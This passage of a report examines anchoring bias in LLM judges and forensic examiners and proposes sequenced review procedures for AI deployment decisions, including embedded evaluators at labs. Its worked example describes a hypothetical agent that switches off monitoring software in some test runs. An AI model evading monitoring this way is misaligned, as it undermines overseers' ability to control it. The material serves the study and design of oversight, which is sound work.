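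To find where in the model the effect arises, Huang and colleagues used activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B. They disrupted the model's processing, then restored its internal activity at one point at a time and checked how much of the original answer came back. Restoring activity at the anchor and at the words "higher" and "lower" made a difference only in the first half of the model's layers. The researchers conclude that anchoring is "shallow", meaning it happens early, before the model forms more abstract representations of the question. They tested only ten questions on this one model.

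Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, found that the layers that matter most for anchoring differ between models. They turned 100 factual questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, one of which was the anchor. Each prompt mentioned a slot machine and gave either the anchor or a meaningless string of the same length. They then ranked the connections between the model's components by how much they contributed to the anchor's effect. In Llama, the important connections were mostly in the earlier layers, as Huang and colleagues had found, but in Qwen they were in the middle and later layers.

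High and low anchors shared about two thirds of their most important connections, and the connections found with one kind of anchor accounted for nearly all of the effect of the other. This suggests that a fix for alarming numbers might also work for reassuring ones. However, the fix might stop working after further training. With low anchors, the top 5% of connections in the base version of Qwen accounted for 92% of the effect in that version. When Owusu and colleagues chose the connections by studying the version trained to follow instructions, those connections accounted for only 29%.

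These studies of internal mechanisms used small models and short factual questions, so they can't show how a frontier model combines a developer's verdict with hundreds of pages of test results.

### Reasoning and warnings

Researchers disagree about whether making a model reason before it answers reduces anchoring. In the experiments by Huang and colleagues, the two reasoning models were the least anchored, on 22% and 25% of questions. But GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length before answering, was anchored on only 27%, and the models differ in many other ways, so reasoning may not explain the gap. Jhang describes one study in which reasoning models were less anchored in simulated price negotiations, and another in which anchoring persisted in the stronger GPT models even when the researchers told them to reason step by step.

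Comparing the same model under two prompts is a fairer test. When GPT-4.1 graded the summary mentioned above, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that the prior scores lowered its grade by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt and by 0.63 points when it had to reason step by step. The anchoring index also rose from 0.27 to 0.51.

An instruction to disregard the earlier score brought the index down to about zero, so the size of that score no longer mattered, but seeing one still lowered the grade by 0.46 points. This drop slightly understates the warning's benefit, because the warning also raised the grade GPT-4.1 gave without a prior score, from 4.25 to 4.50. With a prior score, the average grade was 4.04 with the warning and 3.82 without it, and only the warned average was above the pass mark.

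The warning did better on the compliance messages.

| GPT-4.1's instructions | Accuracy without the wrong label | Accuracy with the wrong label | Correct answers that switched to the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 76.3% | 68.5% | 17 of 167 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 68.0% | 62.6% | 20 of 149 |
| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% | 7 of 163 |

Step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4.1 less accurate here even without a misleading label. But both remedies helped on the messages the older classifier had mislabeled. When shown the old label, GPT-4.1 corrected 22.5% of these errors under either instruction, twice as many as with the ordinary prompt. It would still have corrected more without the label.

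Reasoning may help when it brings in facts unrelated to the anchor. Huang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning mentioned the anchor less often on questions where the anchor had little effect. A grader has no such facts to recall, and an earlier score looks like relevant evidence. Longer reasoning may therefore give the grader more opportunities to use that score. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly.

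Another approach is to have the model set its own standard before it answers. Huang and colleagues found that this cut the share of comparison questions on which Llama-3.1-8B was anchored from 38% to 19%, but it made both models they tried it on more susceptible to irrelevant numbers.

General instructions to be careful were no more dependable in the criminal cases. Telling GPT-4o to take its time and reason thoroughly narrowed the gap between the two orders by about 0.3 points, but the same instruction had no effect on GPT-5.2. Telling GPT-5.2 to be ready to justify its rating widened the gap by about 0.4 points. Auditors showed less recency when they had to explain their decision in a memo, but they actually wrote the explanation, whereas Bessis and colleagues told the models to give only a number.

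### When the summary already gives the verdict

Suppose a company asks a language model to rate the risk described in a system card, and the first-page summary labels the risk "very low". The experiments make it likely that this label would influence the rating. The compliance test is the closest match, because GPT-4.1 saw a verdict from an earlier assessment in the same categories it had to use. It followed that verdict on some messages it would otherwise have judged correctly.

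Anything more specific is inference, because none of these studies gave a judge a long report with a verdict in its summary, and the random prior scores were all unfavourable. A reassuring label could have a smaller or larger effect than a failing score. The compliance messages came with only a label, while a summary also presents selected evidence in the developer's words, which could change how the model interprets the later chapters. But a full report also gives the model much more evidence it could use to disagree with the verdict.

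The verdict and the order of the findings could also influence a model in opposite ways. If the model shows a recency effect, as GPT-4o did in the criminal cases, an alarming chapter near the end might offset a reassuring summary. If it keeps its first answer, as GPT-5.1 did on some of the problems in *DERELAB*, the summary might outweigh the chapter.

A company could measure the combined influence on its own judge by having it rate the same report with and without the developer's verdict. A difference between the ratings would not prove that the judge made a mistake, since the developer may have unpublished evidence. But if the company wants a second opinion on the evidence, the rating made without the verdict would be closer to that.

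## Does controlling what examiners see, and when, reduce bias?

Forensic examiners face a similar problem to safety reviewers. They compare evidence from a crime scene with a suspect's fingerprints or DNA, and they often know what the police expect them to find. Some laboratories now withhold that information or reveal it only after the examiner has recorded a first analysis. Experiments show that misleading information can change examiners' conclusions, but there is much less evidence that delaying access to such information solves the problem.

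### A fingerprint from Madrid

After the Madrid train bombings, senior FBI examiners concluded with "100%" certainty that a fingerprint linked to the attack belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a Muslim lawyer in Oregon. Their mistake led to his arrest. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) describes several points at which bias could have entered. A computer search had ranked Mayfield's print as similar to the one from Madrid. The examiners compared the two prints side by side without first analysing each on its own, and they knew that he was on an FBI watch list. Those who checked the match also knew their colleague's conclusion. The US Justice Department's inspector general found that confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret evidence to fit one's expectations, had contributed to the error.

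Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, used this case to test five fingerprint experts with an average of 17 years' experience. The experts had agreed to be tested at some point in the next 12 months but did not know when. A colleague then showed each expert a pair of prints and said it was the pair that the FBI had wrongly matched in the Madrid case. The pair was actually one that the same expert had declared a match in a real investigation about five years earlier. Two other experts, who knew nothing about the study, confirmed that all five pairs matched.

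The experts were told to ignore the background story, but only one still called the prints a match. Three said the prints definitely did not match, and one said there was too little information to decide.

Only five experts took part, and no comparison group re-examined old cases without a misleading story, so some of the five might have changed their minds anyway. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint experts who saw the same prints twice reached a different conclusion 10% of the time. If that rate applied here, the chance of at least four of the five changing their conclusions would be about 1 in 2,000. The story therefore probably influenced them, though the true effect could be much smaller than four out of five.

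The story was also an unusually strong hint, because anyone told by a trusted colleague that two prints are known not to match has good reason to doubt that they match. The experts erred by reporting this doubt as though it came from the prints.

In a second study from 2006, *Why experts make errors*, Dror and Charlton gave each of six experts eight of their own old cases. This time the effect was much weaker. According to Langenburg's *Issues of Bias and Statistics*, the experts changed 6 of their 48 conclusions, 4 of them when the researchers supplied misleading context. If half the cases had such context, as seems likely, the experts changed 17% of their conclusions with it and 8% without it. With so few changes, that gap could easily be due to chance.

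### Working backwards from the suspect

Withholding a watch list is simple in principle, because an examiner doesn't need it to compare fingerprints. The suspect's own print or DNA profile can also bias the examiner, but it is harder to withhold because the comparison requires it.

For example, an analyst who knows a suspect's DNA profile may read an ambiguous sample to fit it. At each tested location, a person has two genetic variants, called alleles, which analysts label with numbers. Suppose a degraded sample has a clear signal for allele 12 and faint signals for 14 and 15, either of which could be noise. An analyst who knows that the suspect has 12 and 15 may decide that the 15 is real and the 14 is noise. If the suspect had 12 and 14, the same analyst might decide the opposite. This reasoning is circular, because the suspect's profile determines how the analyst reads the sample, and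 that reading then counts as evidence against the suspect.

Circular reasoning also makes the match look rarer than it is. If 1% of people have alleles 12 and 14 and another 1% have 12 and 15, the analyst will report that only 1% of people share the suspect's alleles, when 2% would have matched. With the same ambiguity at ten independent locations, the analyst would overstate the match's rarity by a factor of about 1,000.

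Krane, Ford, Gilder and colleagues (2008), in *Sequential Unmasking*, proposed a procedure to prevent this. A case manager knows the full case and controls what reaches the analyst, who works in this order:

1. The analyst examines the crime-scene sample without seeing anyone's profile. They record which alleles it contains, how many people contributed to it and how likely it is that the test missed some alleles.
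2. They write down which alleles would include or exclude a person as a possible contributor.
3. The case manager reveals the profile of anyone whose DNA should be there, such as the victim of a sexual assault. The analyst works out what the unknown person contributed and updates the written criteria.
4. The laboratory calculates how common people who meet those criteria are in the relevant populations.
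5. The analyst finally sees the suspects' profiles and checks them against the criteria.

In the example, the analyst would have to interpret the faint signals before learning which reading would implicate the suspect. If they couldn't tell which reading was right, they would have to accept either pair of alleles and report 2%. Krane and colleagues point out that laboratories already interpret samples without a suspect's profile when they search a DNA database for an unknown offender.

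### Limits on second thoughts

Sequential unmasking let analysts revise their first analysis as often as they liked after seeing the suspect's profile, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson, Meissner and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documenting a biased revision makes it visible but doesn't prevent it. They also thought banning revisions completely would go too far, because seeing the reference sample can alert an examiner to an oversight.

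Their alternative, linear sequential unmasking (LSU), keeps the same order but limits later changes. A laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features to their first analysis but not delete any. It could also base the limits on how confident examiners were in each feature before seeing the suspect's sample, which they might record as green, yellow or red. An examiner who marked a ridge in a smudged fingerprint red, meaning questionable, could later revise that judgment fairly easily. If the mark was green, the laboratory could forbid the change or ask an examiner who doesn't know about the suspect to review it.

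If the ratings show that an examiner is unsure about many features, several examiners could analyse the mark separately and then agree on a reading before any of them sees the suspect's print. Dror and colleagues cite an FBI study in which an examiner who made a wrong identification had substantially changed the first analysis after seeing the reference print. This is a reason to be suspicious of late changes, but it doesn't show which limit would prevent the most errors.

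### Extending the order to everything in the file

LSU suits work in which an examiner compares two samples. In 2021, Itiel Dror and Jeff Kukucka extended it to other kinds of forensic work, such as examining a body or a crime scene. Their version, LSU-Expanded (LSU-E), is also meant to reduce random inconsistency between examiners. It orders the information in a case by three criteria:

- Biasing power is how strongly a piece of information pushes the examiner toward a particular conclusion. *Operation Makalu air crash*, which discusses how experts identify victims, gives the example of asking a relative whether the deceased had a particular tooth extracted. The question suggests its own answer.
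- Objectivity is how little the meaning of the information depends on who interprets it. A photograph of a victim's teeth is usually more objective than a dentist's chart of them.
- Relevance is how essential the information is to the task. A record of fillings and crowns helps to identify a body, while a history of gum disease helps much less.

The examiner starts with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a pathologist who examines the body before learning anything else about the case. *Biased and Biasing* applies the same principle to detectives, who should watch camera footage before reading eyewitness statements.

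Quigley-McBride and colleagues turned LSU-E into a worksheet. The person filling it in lists each piece of information and its source, rates it from 1 to 5 on each criterion, explains the ratings and writes down how to limit any bias. The worksheet rates subjectivity and irrelevance instead of objectivity and relevance, so that lower scores are always better. The table below applies their suggested ratings for each type of information to the Mayfield case.

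| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | How to handle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The print from Madrid | 1 | 3 | 1 | Analyse and document it first |
| The ranking from the computer search | 4 | 4 | 3 | Reveal it after a first analysis of the candidates |
| Mayfield's own prints | 4 | 4 | 1 | Reveal them after the analysis of the Madrid print |
| Mayfield's background | 4 | 4 | 5 | Withhold it |
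| The first examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 | Withhold it from the examiner who checks the match |

Controlling the computer ranking takes the most steps. A second analyst runs the search and shuffles the candidates, so the main examiner can't tell which one the computer ranked highest. The main examiner compares all of them with the Madrid print and records a conclusion before seeing the ranking. If the ranking then changes their mind, they must document and justify the change.

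The worksheet still requires judgment. Mayfield's prints were both essential and highly biasing, so one criterion favors showing them to the examiner and another favors withholding them, and someone has to decide how to balance the two. Quigley-McBride and colleagues suggest that laboratories could withhold anything that scores above a cut-off, but they do not propose one. Whoever fills in the worksheet must also see the biasing information, and Krane and colleagues had already warned that a case manager might accidentally leak it to the analyst.

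### How well established is the bias?

Two critics of the original DNA proposal questioned whether there was a problem to solve. The biologist Jeffrey Wells wrote that nobody knew how common such bias was in DNA analysis. If laboratories adopted the procedure, nobody would know whether it had helped.

Brent Ostrum, a document examiner at Canada's border agency, reviewed the eight studies that Krane and colleagues had cited. He objected that several had tested only students. In one of those, 48 forensic science students showed no effect of context. Another study, of 180 mental health experts who assessed insanity pleas, found no significant bias. Ostrum accepted that the two fingerprint studies from 2006 provided some support, but noted that most of the changes were away from a match. In the second study, experts changed 5 of 24 earlier matches but only 1 of 24 exclusions. So these studies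 mainly show experts abandoning correct matches, while the Mayfield error was a false match.

Krane and colleagues replied that wrong exclusions matter too, because they can let guilty people go free, and that in real cases the context usually points toward guilt. They also defended a 1984 experiment by Larry Miller on forged cheques. Four of its 12 participants, whom Ostrum had dismissed as college students, were working document examiners who had qualified as experts in court, and the others had completed their training. Six participants received biasing information and handwriting from one suspect, and four of them wrongly concluded that the suspect had signed the cheques. The other six received handwriting from three suspects without the biasing information, and all of them correctly cleared everyone. The difference is large for such a small experiment, but the number of suspects could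 partly explain it.

Researchers have since found context effects in many more fields. Quigley-McBride and colleagues list studies from 16 forensic domains, including DNA mixtures, bloodstains and skeletal remains. The list includes only studies that found an effect, so it shows that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs. Information from a computer can have the same influence. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants thought a face looked more like the culprit's when they saw it with a higher similarity score, supposedly from the software, which the researchers had assigned at random.

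*Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a mathematical model by William Thompson, which found that the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly if irrelevant information makes examiners less strict about declaring a match. This result counts against the argument, made by some people, that context makes examiners more accurate because a confession or a criminal record can be real evidence of guilt.

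Hearing about a confession can make a fingerprint examiner's match weaker evidence. Suppose an examiner who sees only the prints declares a match for 90% of pairs that come from the same person and 1% of pairs that don't. A match is then 90 times as likely if the suspect left the print than if they didn't. After hearing about a confession, the examiner becomes less strict, and the rates rise to 95% and 5%. The examiner now misses fewer true matches but declares five times as many false ones, so a match is only 19 times as likely if the suspect left the print. A jury that hears about both the match and the confession would also count the confession twice, because it already influenced the match. Similarly, readers count a report's findings twice when they treat its headline as separate evidence.

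### A direct test of sequencing

Evidence that context biases examiners, however strong, does not show that moving that context within the file reduces the bias. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) tested whether putting the relevant information first reduces bias in criminal risk assessment. They ran a preregistered experiment with 308 people, most of whom had no experience of such assessments, and knew of no earlier study of the question.

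The participants watched a 90-second video about a scale that predicts whether a sexual offender will commit another crime. They then read about a fictional man imprisoned for raping a colleague, and answered four of the scale's questions about his age and criminal history. Next, they learned that the correct result was a below-average risk, with a 12% chance of another violent offence within five years. Finally, they said whether their own assessment was higher than, lower than or equal to the scale's result.

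Some participants also read details that the scale doesn't use, such as the man's lack of empathy for his victim. One group read them before completing the scale, another read them afterwards, and a third never saw them.

| Group | People | Completed the scale correctly | Departed from the scale's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never saw the extra details | 106 | 81% | 48% |
| Saw them before the scale | 99 | 68% | 76% |
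| Saw them after the scale | 103 | 77% | 72% |

Nearly everyone who departed from the result rated the man as more dangerous than the result indicated. The data were about 21.5 times as likely if the extra details increased departures as if they made no difference. The data were also about 7.5 times as likely if showing the details later made no difference as if it reduced departures. The average departure was, if anything, slightly larger when people saw the details later.

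This is fairly good evidence that sequencing did not eliminate the bias in this task, but it does not rule out a partial benefit. A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the experiment could not have reliably detected a reduction of about half. When Oberlader and Verschuere excluded people who had completed the scale incorrectly, the evidence against a benefit fell from 7.5 to a weak 2.75.

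The result makes sense because people made their final judgment after seeing the details, so completing the scale first could not stop the details from influencing it. In each group that saw the details, more than half of the participants justified a higher rating by pointing to something specific about the case. Many auditors also gave more weight to the evidence they read last, so moving biasing information to the end could increase its influence on a final judgment.

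Sequencing may have helped with the earlier step. Of those who had already read the extra details, 68% completed the scale correctly, compared with 79% of everyone else. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time. But this comparison was not planned, and those who read the details first may have made more mistakes simply because they had more to read. If the benefit is real, it is the one LSU was designed to provide, because the extra details could not affect an analysis that people had already finished.

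### Was it a fair test?

Jeff Kukucka and Adele Quigley-McBride, who helped develop LSU-E and its worksheet, criticized the experiment in a published commentary. Oberlader and Verschuere replied in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy* (2025).

The critics' main objection was that LSU-E would have withheld the irrelevant details from participants entirely. The experiment's results support withholding them, since people who never saw them departed from the scale much less often. Oberlader and Verschuere replied that withholding such details is often impossible in forensic psychology. A fingerprint examiner knows which marks matter, but psychologists have little guidance on what to consider, and German law requires a case-specific risk assessment, for which they must read the whole file.

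The experiment is not a fair test of LSU-E for fingerprint work, where a case manager can remove the suspect's criminal record. It is more informative about jobs in which the reviewer must eventually see everything. Safety reviewers often must, because the developer's argument is part of what they assess and experts may disagree about which details are relevant.

Kukucka and Quigley-McBride also objected that participants learned the correct score, which doesn't happen in real cases. This is a serious limitation because if the extra details caused someone to complete the scale incorrectly, the feedback corrected the mistake before the final assessment. Any advantage of scoring the man first would have largely disappeared. Oberlader and Verschuere accepted that the feedback made the task less realistic, but said they needed it so that untrained participants would all start from the same score.

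The critics also noted that the design could not show how people's thinking changed as they read. Oberlader and Verschuere agreed, and added that the experiment had tested only one part of LSU-E. For example, participants did not have to document how each new piece of information changed their assessment. Auditors who had to write a memo explaining their decision showed a smaller recency effect, so documentation might have made a difference here too. Oberlader and Verschuere still call LSU-E "promising" and want researchers to test the full procedure on experts.

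### Working examiners and the cost of the procedure

A convincing test would randomly assign working examiners to ordinary or sequenced case files and use cases with known answers. Such evidence is scarce, but some studies of professionals have tested related safeguards. In an experiment by Murrie and colleagues, described by Oberlader and Verschuere, trained practitioners rated an offender as more dangerous when they thought the prosecution had hired them than when they thought the defence had. This bias was smaller with a highly standardised scale than with one that left more to their judgment, so clear scoring rules may help even when the order of information stays the same.

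Another safeguard is an evidence lineup, in which the examiner compares the crime-scene print with prints from several people without knowing which print is the suspect's. Quigley-McBride and colleagues, citing research on expert fingerprint examiners, rate the biasing power of a lineup at 2 and that of the usual single-suspect comparison at 4. They attribute the improvement to greater caution among examiners, which should reduce false matches but could also lead examiners to miss some real ones.

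Laboratories have adopted sequencing without waiting for a definitive trial. The FBI put more emphasis on working from the evidence to the suspect, partly in response to the inspector general's findings on Mayfield. According to the US Department of Justice, Costa Rica's forensic service has introduced LSU in its document section, along with training and blind tests of examiners' skills, and is using that experience to prepare for wider adoption. Because it introduced these measures together, it would be hard to attribute any improvement to LSU alone.

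Krane and colleagues defended early adoption of sequential unmasking by saying it had "virtually no cost", but they gave no figures. Changing the order of an analyst's work may indeed take little extra effort. The full procedure needs more staff time, because someone has to screen the file, another analyst may have to run the database search, and a further examiner has to check the result without knowing the first conclusion. A small laboratory may not have enough qualified people to keep these roles separate. *Developing Effective Methods for Addressing Contextual Bias in Forensic Science* (2018), which covers bloodstain and handwriting analysis, acknowledges that withholding information is difficult in practice, partly because examiners still need enough of it to do their work properly. Quigley-McBride and colleagues recommend one shared worksheet per case to avoid duplicate entries, and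 note that few laboratories have published accounts of how they implemented linear sequential unmasking.

The procedure could also make a conclusion more persuasive without making it more accurate. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite research in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert's testimony when told the expert had followed procedures to limit bias. They see this as a benefit, which it is if the procedures work. If a laboratory only moves biasing information to a later page, as in Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment, jurors may trust the expert more without good reason.

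## How could a deployment review be arranged, and how could the arrangement be tested?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how the order or headline of an AI safety report affects readers' willingness to deploy the system. So a company that wants to reduce anchoring in its release decisions has to borrow a procedure from another field, and nobody knows yet how well it would work.

The closest experiments involve much smaller tasks. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models* (2026), 20 people rated headlines about 30 real events. Each event had two headlines, and each person saw only one of them. The average rating differed by 0.76 points between the two versions, and language models from four families shifted in the same direction. Giving the models the body of the article weakened the effect but did not remove it. This is weak evidence that the evidence in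 a system card may not fully cancel out the effect of its headline.

*Safer or Luckier?* (2025) tested 11 LLM judges on safety, but only by having them compare pairs of answers. The order of the answers shifted Claude 3 Haiku's results by up to 29 percentage points. Nine of the judges also shifted by more than two points when an answer opened with an apology, which has no bearing on the answer's safety. These models are now old, and none had to weigh a long report.

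### What the templates leave open

Proposals for better reports mostly cover what a report should contain. In 2025, Staufer and colleagues proposed the audit card, a checklist for evaluators, who would justify their methods, state their assumptions and limitations, and explain who they are, what they tested and how, what access they had, how they were chosen and paid, and who reviewed the work. Evaluators could publish the card separately or add it to a system card.

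The checklist includes an executive summary for non-technical readers, but the main paper doesn't specify whether the limitations should come before the conclusion. A developer could complete every item and still put "very low risk" on page 1 and the limits of its tests on page 200. Staufer and colleagues did not test the cards on readers. They interviewed 10 experts, some of whom said policymakers have little time and read evaluation reports only at a high level. Several thought each group of readers should have its own priorities.

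For one item on the checklist, evaluators would list the changes, such as further training or a new use, that would make their findings out of date. This could stop readers from relying on a headline finding after its evidence no longer applies. None of the 20 reports that Staufer and colleagues examined included such a list.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, built a website that covers 5,816 models and about 102,000 results. To serve different readers, it presents the same records in two modes, opening in a summary mode with the option to switch to a research mode. If a developer has not published its test settings, the research mode lists the missing ones and the summary mode displays "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

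Each benchmark's summary has three fixed entries: what the benchmark measures, its main caveat and whom it is for. The caveat therefore always appears beside the basic description. The site gives no grades or pass marks of its own, and readers can trace an overall score to the test and scoring rule behind it.

The site also shows whether a score came from the developer or from someone else. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 cases, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold. A single score at the top of a report may therefore be an unreliable anchor even when the developer has reported it honestly.

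There is little evidence from users. Reuel and colleagues report generally positive feedback from interviews, including one participant who called the time saved "huge", but systematic usability tests are still to come. Nobody has measured whether either mode leads to better decisions. Many busy readers will probably read only the summary mode, so its wording could matter more than everything in the research mode.

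A template cannot make readers form a judgment before they see someone else's. For that, a company needs a review procedure.

### One review from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to release an agent that operates customers' computers. An external reviewer must judge whether the agent would switch off monitoring software that gets in its way. A coordinator who takes no part in the judgment prepares the file using the LSU-E worksheet. The worksheet's ratings run from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The ratings here are illustrative, and another coordinator might reasonably choose different ones.

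| Material | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | When the reviewer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model (how the agent could cause harm) | 2 | 4 | 1 | First |
| Test design | 2 | 2 | 1 | Second |
| Raw transcripts | 2 | 1 | 1 | Third |
| Grader scores | 4 | 3 | 2 | Fourth |
| Developer's conclusion | 5 | 5 | 3 | Fifth |
| Launch date | 4 | 1 | 5 | After signing the review |

Reviewers would need to read the threat model and the test design before the transcripts to know which actions counted as failures, even though the transcripts would come first on the ratings alone. The launch date is a plain fact, so it scores well on objectivity, but reviewers learn nothing about the agent from it.

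The review then goes as follows:

1. **Threat model.** The reviewer reads a short description of the product and lists ways in which the agent could evade monitoring. Only then do they open the developer's threat model, because a narrow one could limit what they think of. They note anything it omits and write down a standard for release: the agent must switch off monitoring in fewer than 1% of test runs.
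2. **Test design.** The developer ran 400 tasks in which the monitoring software slowed the agent down. The reviewer records what this test could miss, such as an agent that behaves better when it recognises a test.
3. **Transcripts.** The coordinator draws 60 of the 400 transcripts at random and removes the scores. The reviewer finds that the agent switched off monitoring in three of them. That is 5%, although with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 14%. The reviewer records "moderate risk, do not release yet", with reasons and a level of confidence, and the coordinator locks the entry.
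4. **Grader scores.** The developer's LLM judge flagged 8 of the 400 runs, or 2%, but only one of the reviewer's three. The reviewer rereads the other two, confirms that they are failures and records that 2% is probably too low.
5. **Developer's conclusion.** The report rates the risk "very low". It explains that the failures came from an earlier version of the agent and that the corrected version had none in 200 runs.
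6. **Launch date.** The reviewer signs the review before learning the date. The release committee, which has to plan around it, already knows.

The 200 clean runs are new evidence, so the reviewer has a good reason to change the rating. But at 95% confidence, they are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.5%, which is above the 1% standard. About 300 clean runs would bring that limit down to 1%. The reviewer lowers the rating to "low" and recommends release only if another 100 runs are clean. A reviewer who had started with the developer's conclusion might easily have thought 200 runs were enough.

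The log entry for this change records the old rating, the new one, the document that prompted the change, and whether the reason was a new fact, a mistake in the earlier analysis, or deference to the developer. If the reason was deference, the committee shouldn't count the reviewer's agreement as independent support.

The committee should receive both the rating the reviewer locked in before seeing the developer's conclusion and the final rating. In Oberlader and Verschuere's experiment, extra details swayed people's final judgments even when they arrived late, so the developer's conclusion could also sway the reviewer's final rating. The locked rating at least preserves the reviewer's judgment without that influence.

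### Four versions for a language model

A company can show an LLM reviewer the same report in several versions, because a fresh conversation has no memory of the last one. Suppose it asks for the probability that the agent will evade monitoring in normal use, and runs each of four versions 20 times. The average answers might look like this:

| Version of the report | Reassuring chapters first | Worrying chapters first |
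|---|---|---|
| With the developer's summary | 12% | 18% |
| Without the summary | 24% | 30% |

In this invented example, including the summary lowers the estimate by 12 points, and putting the reassuring chapters first lowers it by 6. If the company sends anything above 20% to a human expert, the agent passes only when the summary is included, whichever chapters come first. Averaging all four answers would hide this. Reporting 27% as the model's estimate from the findings alone, along with the summary's 12-point effect, would be more informative. That effect may partly reflect evidence that the developer hasn't published.

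Later chapters may repeat the verdict, as in the Mythos Preview card, so the company should cut every statement of it, not just the first page. It should put neutral text of similar length where the summary was, so that a shorter prompt can't explain a difference in the results. Chapters that depend on each other have to move together. The model also needs to work without web search, or it may look up the developer's rating.

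### Reasons to show the reviewer more

Reviewers need context to interpret test results. In the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5, for example, the sabotage had begun before the model took over. This is a good reason to explain the test design to reviewers before they open the transcripts, but they don't need to see the developer's risk rating.

Reviewers usually know the developer's position already, and this objection is harder to answer. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it could also draw on non-public material from an earlier review. Anyone with that history can guess that the next report will say "low" or "very low". The company could add a second reviewer who has never worked with the developer, or ask the regular reviewer to write down the rating they expect the developer to give. If the regular reviewer's own ratings always match those guesses, the reviewer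 may be anchored, although the reviewer and the developer may both be right.

Time is also short. Some experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues described a conflict between the time an evaluation needs and commercial pressure to release quickly. Locking and logging every judgment about a 300-page system card would be impractical. A reviewer could reserve the full procedure for the two or three claims that would change the decision and read the rest normally.

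The most serious objection is that withholding material can hide errors. The developer's argument shows which assumptions matter most, and a reviewer who knows exactly what the developer claims can look for a counterexample. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, favours starting from those claims. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims.

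The two approaches are compatible if the file separates the claim from the verdict. The reviewer needs the claim, such as "The agent does not switch off monitoring", to know what to test. Only the verdict, such as "We found the risk to be very low", needs to wait, because it suggests a conclusion to the reviewer. The coordinator should also be independent of the developer and list everything withheld, with the stage at which the reviewer will see it. Otherwise a developer could use bias as an excuse to keep awkward documents out of the review.

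### Evaluators inside the company

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, external evaluators often tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release. By then the developer had probably formed a view of the risk. Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company, could examine evidence before anyone has written a conclusion.

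Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, and the company can require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

A METR review published the following month shows what deeper access can add to a headline claim. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document put the central estimate just below two and called a higher true figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Both descriptions fit 1.97, but they give quite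 different impressions of how close the company was to a factor of 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold. METR was again reviewing a finished report, so it had Anthropic's conclusion as well as the evidence. With its new access, METR could in principle record its own estimate before Anthropic drafts its next report.

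OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four embedded assessors in November, and their assignments differ in ways that matter for anchoring. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model learns from rewards. It can sample monitoring records and saved versions of the model, and it sets its own priorities within agreed limits. This assignment probably gives an evaluator the best opportunity to see the evidence first.

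Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an evaluation that starts from four claims, one of which is that training did not encourage models to undermine their developers' controls. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI assessing them. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, begins a six-week pilot in December. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the material its staff may see, including many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and the documents that argue the system is safe enough. The terms don't set a reading order. Transluce could read the transcripts first and record a judgment before opening the safety argument, with almost no extra effort.

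Different readers will get different versions of Transluce's findings. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can request redactions. Transluce can say publicly if these restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions.

Critics think the access is too narrow. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI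 replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Von Arx argues that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots, which seems right. But employees also pass on the company's opinion of its model, and an evaluator who hears it every day may become anchored without reading a risk report. A team of six could have two members read transcripts and record their ratings before joining the others' interviews.

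An evaluator can also write the risk assessment itself. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and chose its own headline. This removes the developer's headline from the report, but readers may anchor on METR's instead.

### The missing experiment

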